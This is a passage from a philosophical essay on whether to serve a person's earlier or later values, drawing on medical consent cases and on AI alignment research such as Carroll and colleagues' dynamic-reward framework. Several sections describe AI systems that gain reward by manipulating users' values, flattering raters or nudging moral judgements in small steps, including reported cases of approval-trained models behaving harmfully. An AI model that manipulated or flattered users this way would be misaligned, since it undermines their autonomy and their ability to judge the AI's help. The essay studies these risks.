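Some patients now face a mild form of this choice. Psychedelic-assisted therapy combines a drug such as psilocybin with psychotherapy, usually to treat depression, anxiety or addiction. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, cites a pooled analysis of psilocybin experiments on 110 healthy volunteers. About 18% reported that their values had changed for the better and 5% for the worse. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25% and 7%. In a study of heavy smokers who took psilocybin because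 they badly wanted to quit, those who succeeded often described quitting as one of the least important effects, and some came out caring more about other things.

In *A Transformative Trip?*, Beit, Blevins and Evans interviewed 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. Twenty-five reported changes in identity, values, desires or behaviour, most often behaviour. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed 866 people before and after they used psychedelics at retreats or ceremonies. On average, they moved away from the view that everything is physical, and much of the shift remained six months later.

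None of this shows that psychedelics make people more moral. Most of the evidence comes from self-reports, in which users judge themselves by their new values, and people who go to retreats often hope to change. A widely reported study found less authoritarian political views after psilocybin, but only seven patients received the treatment, and a conservative might not call that change an improvement. Jacobs notes that some people get worse and that others have their existing outlook reinforced. *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?* argues that the evidence of transformation in Paul's sense is limited, and that common medical experiences may be just as transformative.

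A treatment can also change someone's values dramatically when nobody expected it to. The journalist Rachel Nuwer reported in 2023 on a former white-nationalist organiser who took MDMA in a University of Chicago experiment on the pleasantness of touch. He came out convinced that love mattered most and began to turn away from the movement. Hardly anyone will regret that change, but it was not part of what he agreed to when he joined the study.

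In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send current to a small region of the brain, most often to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Lewis and colleagues reported in 2015 that 6 of 27 patients and 10 of 23 caregivers thought the patient's personality had changed after the operation. The caregivers may have noticed changes that the patients could not see, or blamed the device for effects of the illness or of altered medication. In a case from 2014, a Dutch man who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music he had never cared much about. The passion faded whenever the stimulation stopped. Case reports like this one attract a lot of attention but provide little evidence of how often such changes happen.

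### What "informed" could mean

Jacobs says informed consent has two functions. It gives doctors permission to do something that would otherwise violate the patient's rights, and it helps patients choose treatments that fit their values. He thinks people considering psychedelic therapy can give this permission if they are carefully prepared. But they can't judge in the usual way whether the treatment fits their values, because they can't foresee the experience and their values may change.

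One answer is that people can consent to the process without knowing the result. The bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti proposed in 2021 that clinicians should warn patients about possible lasting changes, such as becoming more spiritual. They noted that people validly agree to marry or to start ordinary psychotherapy without being able to imagine everything that will follow. Jacobs accepts that people can agree to explore the unknown, but he denies that this is *informed* consent in the medical sense, where a doctor has a duty of care towards a vulnerable patient. The law may require less than this. According to a post on a BMJ blog, it requires a voluntary choice and disclosure of material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, but not a prediction of how the decision will reshape the patient.

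*Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) offers a better reply to Jacobs. Patients often know they want to leave their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do so. A woman with severe depression doesn't have to imagine the psychedelic experience to see that escaping depression fits her values. This reply is less convincing when the evidence that a treatment works is weak, and it helps much less with moral enhancement. A man who is ashamed of his temper wants to change, but someone who is content with his values has no such reason to risk new ones.

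Patients can also talk to people who have had the treatment, as Smith and Paul Appelbaum suggested in 2022. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a problem that Sarah Moss raises for such testimony. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman can't conclude that her own chance is one half unless she knows she isn't in a group with a different rate. Former patients, like the vampires, also judge by the values they have now, so it may be more useful to ask them for facts than for verdicts. A patient who learns from them, or from their parents, that several stopped visiting their parents can decide by her own values whether that worries her.

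Villiger stresses the extent to which patients can reverse course. In ordinary psychotherapy, people change over months and can reconsider after each session. A single psychedelic session can cause lasting change, and the drug may make the patient more suggestible for some time. This favours treatments that work gradually and wear off, but a trial period protects a patient's present values only if the right person decides when it ends.

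Suppose that, by a man's present values, taking a drug permanently would be worth 10 if it went well and −20 if it removed something he treasures. He thinks the bad outcome has a 0.4 chance. Taking the drug is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so he should refuse. Now suppose he can try it for a month, let it wear off and then decide, and a bad month would be worth −1. The trial is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. But if he decides while still on the drug, and the bad outcome leaves him contented, he will keep taking it. The trial is then worth −2 again, even if stopping would have been easy.

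Dutch doctors faced a choice of this kind with a 62-year-old man whose case they described in 2004. His brain stimulator allowed him to move but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Without it, he was lucid but bedridden. The doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Switching it off let him decide with a clear mind after experiencing both states, whereas hardly any patient has experienced both before a first psychedelic session. Even so, he may have misjudged what the manic state was like, since people often misremember their moods.

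He could also have written instructions in advance, naming the changes that would count as failure and someone to watch for them. A patient starting a reversible drug might write that if she loses interest in her children, her sister should have the drug stopped. Her instructions would serve the same purpose as the nobleman's document, but they would work only if doctors followed them even when she, calm and apparently happy, told them not to. The doctors would then have to decide whether her earlier or later self has more authority.

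### Who would take the pill

People seem wary of such treatments even when the choice is theirs. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less central traits, such as concentration. Kindness and empathy were among the traits they least wanted to enhance. People who thought an enhancement was morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but not more willing to take it themselves.

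This fits the later finding by Sun and Goodwin that people are less keen to change their moral traits than to become calmer or more productive, but it does not show that they would refuse to improve by other means. In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) found survey evidence that people care about the means as well as the result. Participants in both studies answered questions about imaginary products, and someone desperate to control his temper might answer differently from a healthy student.

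The wording of an advertisement could overcome people's reluctance to change their central traits. When Riis and colleagues described a drug as enabling people's fundamental selves instead of enhancing them, interest in changing central traits rose, and the preference for changing less central ones disappeared. If most people believe they have a good "true self", as Newman, Bloom and Knobe found, a company can appeal to that belief whatever its drug does. Patients would be more willing to sign a consent form that promised to help them become who they really are, but that promise wouldn't tell them which of their values might change.

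## Whether to serve a person's earlier or later values

When a patient rejects her own advance instructions, her doctors can follow either those instructions or her current wishes. Anyone who acts for another person over a long time can face this choice between earlier and later values, and so can people deciding for themselves. Giving both some weight may seem fairer than picking one.

### A weighted sum of selves

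In his book *Choosing for changing selves*, Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values may change should decide as if for a group made up of her past, present and future selves. In a blog post of the same name, he compares the present self to an office-holder who has the power to decide for now and will later hand it on.

Write *Uᵢ*(*o*) for how much the self at time *i* values outcome *o*, and *αᵢ* for the weight that self receives. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If P(*o* | *a*) is the probability she now gives to outcome *o* if she takes option *a*, that option is worth

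V(*a*) = Σ*ₒ* P(*o* | *a*) × [*α*₁*U*₁(*o*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*o*) + … + *αₙUₙ*(*o*)],

and she should take the option with the highest total. The description of each outcome has to include the values she would have in it, because different options lead to different future selves.

Pettigrew combines the values of a person's different selves but not their beliefs. All the selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if the person relies on the best evidence she has now. But a self with different values can complain if the person leaves those values out.

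One of his examples is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her well. Police work would frustrate her at first, but people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she would probably come to value conformity more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both her present and her later self would put life as a conservation officer at 8. Her present self puts life in the police at 4, while the officer she would become puts it at 9. If her present self has weight *α* and her later self has the rest:

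- conservation is worth 8*α* + 8(1 − *α*) = 8;
- the police is worth 4*α* + 9(1 − *α*) = 9 − 5*α*.

With equal weights, conservation scores 8 and the police 6.5. She should join the police only if her present self gets less than a fifth of the total weight.

The nobleman's figures combine in the same way. Signing his document was worth 10 by his present values and 4 by his later ones, and not signing was worth 4 and 10. The weighted sum makes signing worth 4 + 6*α* and not signing worth 10 − 6*α*, so he should sign if *α*, the weight on his present self, is more than half. Which self he should obey now depends on how large *α* should be, and the formula doesn't determine that.

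Pettigrew finds few constraints on how much weight people should give their past and future selves, and he thinks those few are closer to moral requirements than rational ones. In his view, future selves deserve some weight because they will live with the results, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices. He imagines a student, Roshni, whose late grandmother put her own interests aside to teach her and hoped she would go to university. If Roshni is leaning slightly against going, she may reasonably let her grandmother's wish change her mind. Pettigrew thinks people may treat their own past selves the same way, although other philosophers, such as Richard Brandt, think it strange to consult desires one no longer has.

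He also suggests giving more weight to selves with whom one shares more memories, beliefs and values. This is natural, but it favours the wish to preserve one's values. A young socialist who weights his later selves by how far they agree with him will give little weight to the landowner he becomes. Someone who expects to grow wiser has a reason to defer instead to the selves whose views have moved furthest from her present ones.

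### Whether the values have really changed

The choice between a person's earlier and later values arises only if those values have actually changed. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, it seems that Bill should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew argues that Bill still has his old values and is only tempted to act against them, as a person who cares about her health may still reach for the chocolates. Brenda, by contrast, converts after spending days looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she expects to live for many more years. An accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks she may do so, because her values have really changed.

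The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to anyone whose inner life is less clear than Bill's. A bystander who disapproves of a change can always call it temptation.

Dementia raises a different difficulty because a person may lose a value without being tempted or changing her mind. Andrew Franklin-Hall describes two such cases in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2024). Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, is content in a care home, where he wanders half undressed and has little privacy. His children know that he used to think privacy and propriety were essential to a dignified life. Ms. Bell happily gives family heirlooms to her neighbours, although keeping them in the family once meant a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

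Franklin-Hall asks whether their former values still affect what is good for them, which is a narrower question than what their families should do. He sets out three answers:

- On the *Presentist Model*, former values do not count. Rebecca Dresser argues that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities, and that it makes no sense to say that dignity or privacy matters to the welfare of many severely impaired patients.
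- On the *Status Model*, present values have sole authority for as long as the person can still value things in the relevant way, and only after that may others look back. Ronald Dworkin requires a sense of one's life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska at first required only the ability to think something worthwhile and to see that one could be wrong about it, and later lowered the bar to the ability to care.
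- On the *Revision Model*, which Franklin-Hall defends, others should consider each value separately. A former value still counts if the person can no longer understand what it was and why she held it, because she has then lost it without revising it. It remains what he calls her "last authentic verdict" on the matter.

An advantage of the Revision Model is that Mr. Amato's present enjoyment of company and his former concern for privacy can both count. Under the Status Model, only one can. Ms. Bell's case depends on why she joked. If she understands why the heirlooms mattered to her and no longer minds, she has revised her view, but she may be joking to hide that she cannot follow the question.

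A Presentist will ask how privacy can benefit a man who neither wants nor notices it. Dworkin held that nothing benefits a person in the deeper sense unless that person endorses it. Franklin-Hall is inclined to agree, so he has to maintain that past endorsement can be enough. This is easier to accept for someone who has lost the ability to judge the matter than for someone who has merely changed.

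The model therefore offers little protection against ordinary drift. Parfit's nobleman remembers his socialism and could explain it to his wife, and Ruth could say why she used to care about poverty. Both can reflect critically on their former values, so by Franklin-Hall's test they are answerable for having dropped them, and their present values count. The nobleman would have a stronger claim on his wife's loyalty if he had lost his ideals because of a disease.

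### An assistant that changes its own instructions

The doctors and families in these cases mostly respond to changes they did not cause. An AI assistant may cause the change itself, and its training may reward it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her, so that she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She would then approve of what the assistant did, even though it would have horrified her when she made her first request.

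To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step and collects a score, or reward, at each step. Their version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

- *S*, the set of states the outside world can be in;
- *A*, the set of actions the AI system can take;
- Θ (the Greek letter theta), the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in;
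- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action *a* when it takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.

Here the system's actions can change θ, and so the rule by which the person scores everything, including the system's past actions. An ordinary decision process has no Θ and only one scoring rule. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *horizon*, *H*, is the number of steps the system plans for. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every scoring rule the person could come to have.

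Treating θ as one more fact about the world and writing a single rule that depends on it would leave the ambiguity in place, because somebody would still have to decide which θ to use to judge each step. If the designers always use the current one, they have chosen an answer without arguing for it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want to see any. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original state. Bob's original values give each step with conspiracy content a score of −100 and each step without it a score of 10. Once he is converted, his values give them scores of 100 and −100. Each version of Bob applies his scores to every step, including steps when he would hold the other values.

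Over three steps, the two simplest policies come out like this:

| Policy | By Bob's original values | By his converted values | By his values at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show him the theories | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show him the theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The last column scores each step by the values Bob has when the system acts. Showing him the theories scores −100 at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at each later step. Over *H* steps that totals −100 + 100(*H* − 1), compared with 10*H* for leaving him alone. For two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. For three they are 100 and 30, so it converts him, and his first objection matters less the further ahead the system plans.

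Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of values and a change that the person cannot undo. A system that scores each moment by the values she holds at that moment will bring about the change if its horizon is long enough and her average score in the long run would be higher after the change than it could be without it.

A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. A system that plans only one step ahead will use a misleading headline to attract a click, even though readers will trust the website less later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid the headline, which is partly why YouTube experimented with longer horizons.

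Someone might reply that Bob's original score wasn't negative enough. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored the first step at −10,000. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep escalating.

Comparing scores can go wrong even when a person's earlier and later selves agree. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first gives 5 to a step where the system does nothing and 0 to a step where it influences her. After the influence changes her, she gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences her against both selves' preference, because her later self gives higher scores. Pettigrew's weighted sum has the same weakness unless the selves'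 utilities share a common scale, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

Most readers will side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues test that reaction with a different story that has the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Some people will think the trainer should nudge her, and others that it should respect her wish to be left alone, but hardly anyone finds the two cases equally troubling. Yet Diana's scores are exactly the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the scores must treat them alike. To distinguish the cases, a rule would have to consider something else, such as how the influence works or whether it leaves the person better able to judge.

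### Derek the poet

Judging everything by the values a person starts with can go badly, even though the system then gains nothing by making him easier to please. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him to start. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

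The best policy by Derek's initial values is to push him into poetry and keep pushing. After the first step he is a poet who would rather not be one, and by his new values each further step scores −10, so fifty more steps total −500. The assistant's own total keeps rising because it still scores each step by his initial values. The assistant doesn't have to want Derek to change, since he loses his ambition as a side effect of fulfilling it.

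Derek's conservative wish might therefore be to have his ambition fulfilled or to go on having it. Scoring by initial values serves only the first wish, unless he also gives a score to keeping his values.

Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to keep someone permanently unhappy for the sake of a goal he has abandoned. That seems right for Derek's poetry, which mostly affects him, but less clear when the goal concerns other people. If the nobleman's assistant made him give away his estate and he regretted it for the rest of his life, the peasants would still have the land.

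### Eight ways of deciding whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when a person's values may change. Each objective either fails in at least one of their examples or requires someone to decide in advance which values are right.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Which wish it favours | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | Neither; it favours any change that raises later scores | Converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead |
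| Final reward | The values the person ends up with | The progressive wish, with no check on whether the change is an improvement | Converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The values the person starts with | The conservative wish | Keeps an already converted Bob converted; makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had at each time without the system | Growth that would have happened anyway | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
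| Constrained real-time reward | The values at each moment, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | Growth that would have happened anyway | Rules out helpful influence and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present values, one step ahead | Neither; it serves whichever self is present | Uses clickbait, pushes Derek into poetry and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Whichever wish the designers favour | Somebody has to choose the values, and pursuing them can still destroy them |
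| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | The conservative wish, unless all the selves welcome a change | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these resemble systems already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. An answer can earn a high rating by flattering the rater or hiding a mistake. Carroll and colleagues stress that these are only rough matches.

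Initial reward locks in a person's values because every later step is scored by the values he started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his values, the system will keep showing him the theories. If he somehow recovers, it will convert him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer and he will say he wants to stay one. A therapy chatbot that learned its client's values while he still endorsed his unhealthy habits of thought could likewise encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

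Final reward is attractive because people often understand their lives better in hindsight, but it ignores every objection the person has stopped making by the end. In Bob's case, this can happen in a single step. The system shows him the theories, he changes, and he scores that step at 100 instead of the 10 he would have given for being left alone. Relying on retrospective endorsement has the same problem, but here the system is also rewarded for producing the endorsement. In Derek's case, the best plan by his final values is to keep him writing until the last step and then leave him alone, so that his ambition returns and he looks back with approval on a life he hated while living it.

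The two objectives based on the person's natural development try to allow growth without letting the system direct it. Natural shifts reward scores each step as the person would have scored it if the system had done nothing. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so every step is scored according to that ambition, and the system still makes him a poet. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by forbidding the system to change how his values develop. The same rule would forbid a tutor to interest a pupil in history if the pupil would never have become interested otherwise.

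### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective, ParetoUD, themselves. The letters "UD" stand for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π has this property if every set of values the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the values θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. The system may influence people under this rule, but only if no version of them would rather it had done nothing.

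The rule works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst. So the system may persuade Taylor to take up either career. (It would have to break the tie somehow, and Taylor might well mind if it did so arbitrarily.)

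Bob's selves have no such common ground, because his original self rates any exposure to the theories below inaction. The system therefore has to do nothing. That is a good result for Bob, but the same rule requires Diana's trainer to leave her on the sofa because her tired self objects. The more a person's possible selves disagree, the less the system may do, and they often disagree about the changes that matter most.

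The rule also gives a veto to possible selves that nobody wants to bring about. Suppose the system could also teach Bob to check sources, and he would welcome the lessons. The system could instead have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, who would object to them. That objection is enough to block the lessons, even if the conspiracy theorist never exists. A designer could exclude him, but would then have to decide which selves deserve a veto, and the rule was meant to make that decision unnecessary.

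Doing nothing also influences how a person's values change. If Ruth had an assistant as she drifted away from her concern for the poor, it might have suggested an evening at a food bank. The Ruth of ten years later could have vetoed the suggestion as a waste of time. Inaction would then have favoured whatever else was changing her, including her employer and her neighbours.

### Evidence outside the examples

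Bob, Derek and Diana are invented cases, which Carroll and colleagues describe as proofs that each objective can fail. The cases do not show how often each objective would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows how the person would score everything in every state, which no real system does. Because the objectives fail even with this knowledge, ignorance of the scores can't be the only problem.

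In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) reported that he and his colleagues took a language model with safety training and trained it further to earn users' approval. Its approval scores rose, but in rare cases it began to behave harmfully. One example involved Pedro, a user with a recorded methamphetamine addiction. This supports the worry about training models to seek approval, though it does not show that the model changed anyone's lasting values.

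In a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen of Britain's AI Security Institute described research with nearly 100,000 participants. In studies that followed people over time, some came to seek more companionship from AI systems while enjoying it less. A system would count this as progress if it measured success by their requests, but not if it measured their enjoyment. Both could be measured at the same moment, so choosing between a person's earlier and later selves would not settle which measure to trust.

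People's moral choices can also shift when no machine is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that participants' moral preferences changed from one session to another, and that some groups gradually relied on fewer of the facts they were given. They may have worked out which facts mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices. Or they may have stopped considering all the information carefully, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. The recorded choices are consistent with both explanations.

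*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the criticism of fixed targets. It argues that designers assume stable values both when they give every user the same fixed set and when they personalise a system to each user's current preferences. Kanwal and Tran want designers to focus mainly on regulating how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences over time. This describes the problem better than "satisfy the user" does, because it can distinguish an assistant that respects Alice's judgement from one that talks her out of it. But designers would still need to know which kinds of development to permit.

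### What the framework leaves out

Three features of the framework limit what we can conclude from it. The first is its baseline. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what happens to a person's values with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. What "doing nothing" means is clear enough for a chatbot that somebody consults once, but not for a news feed, because the company has to put the posts in some order, and even listing them by date will affect what people come to care about.

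The breadth of θ is another complication. A "cognitive state" includes beliefs, moods and tiredness as well as values, because methods that learn from people's behaviour cannot easily separate them. Diana may have the same values on the sofa as at the gym and merely lack the energy to act on them. If so, her case is one of temptation, like Bill's, and the trainer that nudges her may be serving a value she has had all along. Carroll and colleagues accept that changes of belief or appetite should generally not count as changes in what a person wants, but they doubt that anyone can remove all such changes from the data.

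The framework also lets people score actions and their results, but not directly score a change in themselves. Bob's −100 might mean that he finds the theories unpleasant to read, or that he is afraid of coming to believe them, and a system given only the number could not distinguish the two. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people evaluate the move from one set of values to another. Alice partly did this in her original instruction. By asking the assistant to refuse her later requests, she told it which of her future wishes not to trust.

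## How a value learner can weigh wishes for stability against wishes for growth

A value learner could collect meta-preferences like Alice's from everyone and treat them as data, along with what people want to eat, read or vote for. Designers would then have less need to decide for other people whether earlier or later values should count, as they must with each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. But they would still have to decide how much weight to give a meta-preference and what to do when a person's wish to stay the same conflicts with her wish to improve.

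### Armstrong's weighted sum

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described one way to weigh these wishes in a 2019 research agenda, which he later edited. His method doesn't infer people's values from their behaviour alone. As Franklin and colleagues explain, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer can't work out both what someone wants and how rational they are without first making assumptions about values. For example, a man who keeps losing to his daughter at chess may be a poor player, or he may want her to win.

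Armstrong assumes that preferences lie in the comparisons people make in their own minds, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". The value learner finds these comparisons by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation could create preferences the person didn't already have. It weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it, and gives less weight to answers about very strange situations. It then puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up into one utility function.

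Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary preference, a point that Franklin and colleagues also make. A vague wish to be more impartial, for example, wouldn't cancel a deep love for one person.

Suppose that some months after her sister told her she was wronging her stepson, Leo, Marta has a system of this kind plan her weekends. Using invented weights, her preference for spending Saturday with her own two children has a weight of 6, and her preference for spending it with Leo has a weight of 4. She also has a conservative meta-preference, with a weight of 2, to remain a mother who puts her own children first, and a progressive one, with a weight of 3, to become less partial to them. The weight on her own children becomes 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, which is more than Leo's 4, so the system still plans Saturday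 with them. If the progressive meta-preference had a weight of 5, the result would be 6 + 2 − 5 = 3, and the system would plan Saturday with Leo.

If Marta has only the conservative wish, the same arithmetic raises her partiality from 6 to 8, even though she asked to stay as she was. A designer could avoid this by letting a conservative wish cancel other pulls but never raise a weight. This rule would still give 5 and 3 in the cases above.

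*Full toy model for preference learning* applies Armstrong's procedure to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot also has some awkward preferences about objects on the conveyor belt. Its meta-preference that only the bins should matter is stronger than these preferences, so it reduces their weights to zero, the minimum. Another meta-preference, that eggs and cubes should matter equally, narrows the gap between them but is too weak to close it.

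The robot also has a smaller version of the nobleman's problem. At the start it doesn't mind whether it or a second robot does the sorting, but halfway through it will want to have done at least its share. Unless the robot has a meta-preference about which attitude should count, the designers have to choose a default. If it wants its later attitude to count but wrongly predicts what that will be, the procedure can use its actual later attitude. This helps correct ignorance, but if the young nobleman trusted his later self without foreseeing how he would change, the same procedure would give the estate to the landowner he became.

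Armstrong suggests treating preferences about what kind of person one is differently from preferences about the world, because the former seem more fragile. The system could score an outcome by something close to the lowest score among these preferences, rather than by their sum. Scores of 10 and 0 have the same sum as 5 and 5, but the lowest score is 0 in the first pair and 5 in the second. If the lowest score decides, no gain elsewhere could make up for Marta ceasing to be a loving mother. This would give many conservative wishes much stronger protection.

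### How long a period to read

The procedure is meant to identify the preferences a person has at or around a given moment, but Armstrong does not specify how long that period should be. A short period captures passing urges. For example, if the system questions Marta only on the evening after Leo has broken a window, it will infer that she hardly cares about him.

A long period leaves more room for drift and manipulation. Suppose the weight of Marta's love for her own children falls from 6 to 2 during a month at the preacher's retreat. A system that questions her only in that month records 2, while one that averages over the year records about 5.7. But if she stays at the retreat all year, the average is also 2.

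Relying on old answers also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* presents a model in which tying assistants more closely to people's past preferences lowers the population's utility, and faster updating may make up for part of the loss. But fast updating doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Ruth's assistant would stop giving weight to poverty as promptly as Anna's stopped suggesting meat.

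### Growth after values have settled

Armstrong wants to end up with a utility function partly because utility functions tend to be stable. He expects human preferences to stop changing before long, and would rather start from a deliberate synthesis than let them wander until they settle. This seems to leave little room for the progressive wish, but he lists several kinds of growth that would survive:

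- People can go on gaining skills, knowledge and power.
- Learning facts can resemble moral learning. Someone who wants humanity to flourish may become an anarchist if it turns out that people flourish most under anarchism.
- If a system gives everyone's preferences roughly equal weight, society can make moral progress without any individual changing their values.
- People can change how they act, and sometimes what they value, as part of a job or a bargain. A woman might agree to become somewhat more anarchist if the anarchist party moves towards her views in return.

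In all of these, the starting values still govern. Marta might spend more Saturdays with Leo because his own wish for company now counts, but she wouldn't care about him any more than before.

Jane, the music student, wanted instead to care about something whose worth she could not yet see. Armstrong considers a setting that would make people's values a little less selfish over time, but thinks it "feels like a cheat", because they would already know the end point and would just reach it slowly. Suppose Marta's system raises Leo's weight from 4 to 6 over ten years. If she already agrees that 6 is right, the delay only makes Leo wait. If she doesn't, nothing she learns in those ten years can change the final weight.

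The alternative is to let values really change, at least within certain areas. Designers would have to keep such changes from being random, and Armstrong thinks the main difficulty would be the loss of efficiency. A woman who knows she will always want to build a music school can put all her money into it. If she might come to care more about a hospital, she has to hold money back or risk abandoning a half-built school, and either would be a waste by her starting values. A system that serves only those values would therefore make no use of her freedom to change.

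So Armstrong thinks there has to be strong pressure to preserve actual changes, not just the possibility of change. People would accept the loss of efficiency because they value continued moral learning. If the school is worth 100 to the woman when she commits all her money and 80 when she keeps some back, she should stay open only if openness itself is worth more than 20 to her. Armstrong suspects designers would need to build this wish for openness into the procedure from the start.

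The procedure also corrects preferences that depend on factual errors, but a selfish man's utility function will still be selfish. Someone who thinks there may be a moral truth will worry that people with terrible meta-preferences would never find it. Armstrong has said that in such cases he would rely more on their ordinary preferences, but then somebody has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible.

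### Changing only if a condition holds

Armstrong points out that many meta-preferences are conditional. People want to accept a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to give up a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. Some conditions are less flattering. A man may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but drop it if most of his friends do.

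A condition can reconcile the two wishes by keeping them from applying to the same weight at the same time. Marta could tell her system to leave her partiality alone unless she spends ten Saturdays with Leo and still thinks afterwards that she owes him more. The system would follow her conservative wish until she meets that condition, and her progressive wish after that.

But a badly chosen condition can undo the protection. Armstrong's example is the wish to believe a long theory if it sounds convincing. A system could use that wish to get around the rule about short questions, by lecturing Marta for hours and then treating her agreement as proof of what she had wanted all along. Armstrong therefore accepts a condition only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, can satisfy it. He would also give more weight to conditions that fit a consistent story of who the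 person is or wants to be. He notes that many different theories can sound convincing, which may cancel out this wish.

Keeping a conversation short protects a person's values less than it seems to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that asked people why they had rated an event as they did, offered considerations that favoured one direction, and invited a minor adjustment. It was instructed to proceed in small steps and never to tell people outright to change their rating. As the title indicates, the effects lasted. A few polite questions can evidently have some of the effects Armstrong feared from long questioning.

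Conditions that a persuader can't easily control might work better. On the earlier figures, an argument that convinced Nora had only about a 14% chance of being sound. Suppose she agrees to change only if the argument still convinces her after she has read the best reply to it, and that 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones pass this test. The chance that a surviving argument is sound then rises to 0.072/(0.072 + 0.108), or 40%. Most of the arguments that changed her mind would still be unsound, and she needs someone other than the persuader to choose the reply.

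### Voting on gains in wisdom

Under Marta's condition, she gives the verdict herself. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) put the question to other people instead. They asked 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should answer one of three questions, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

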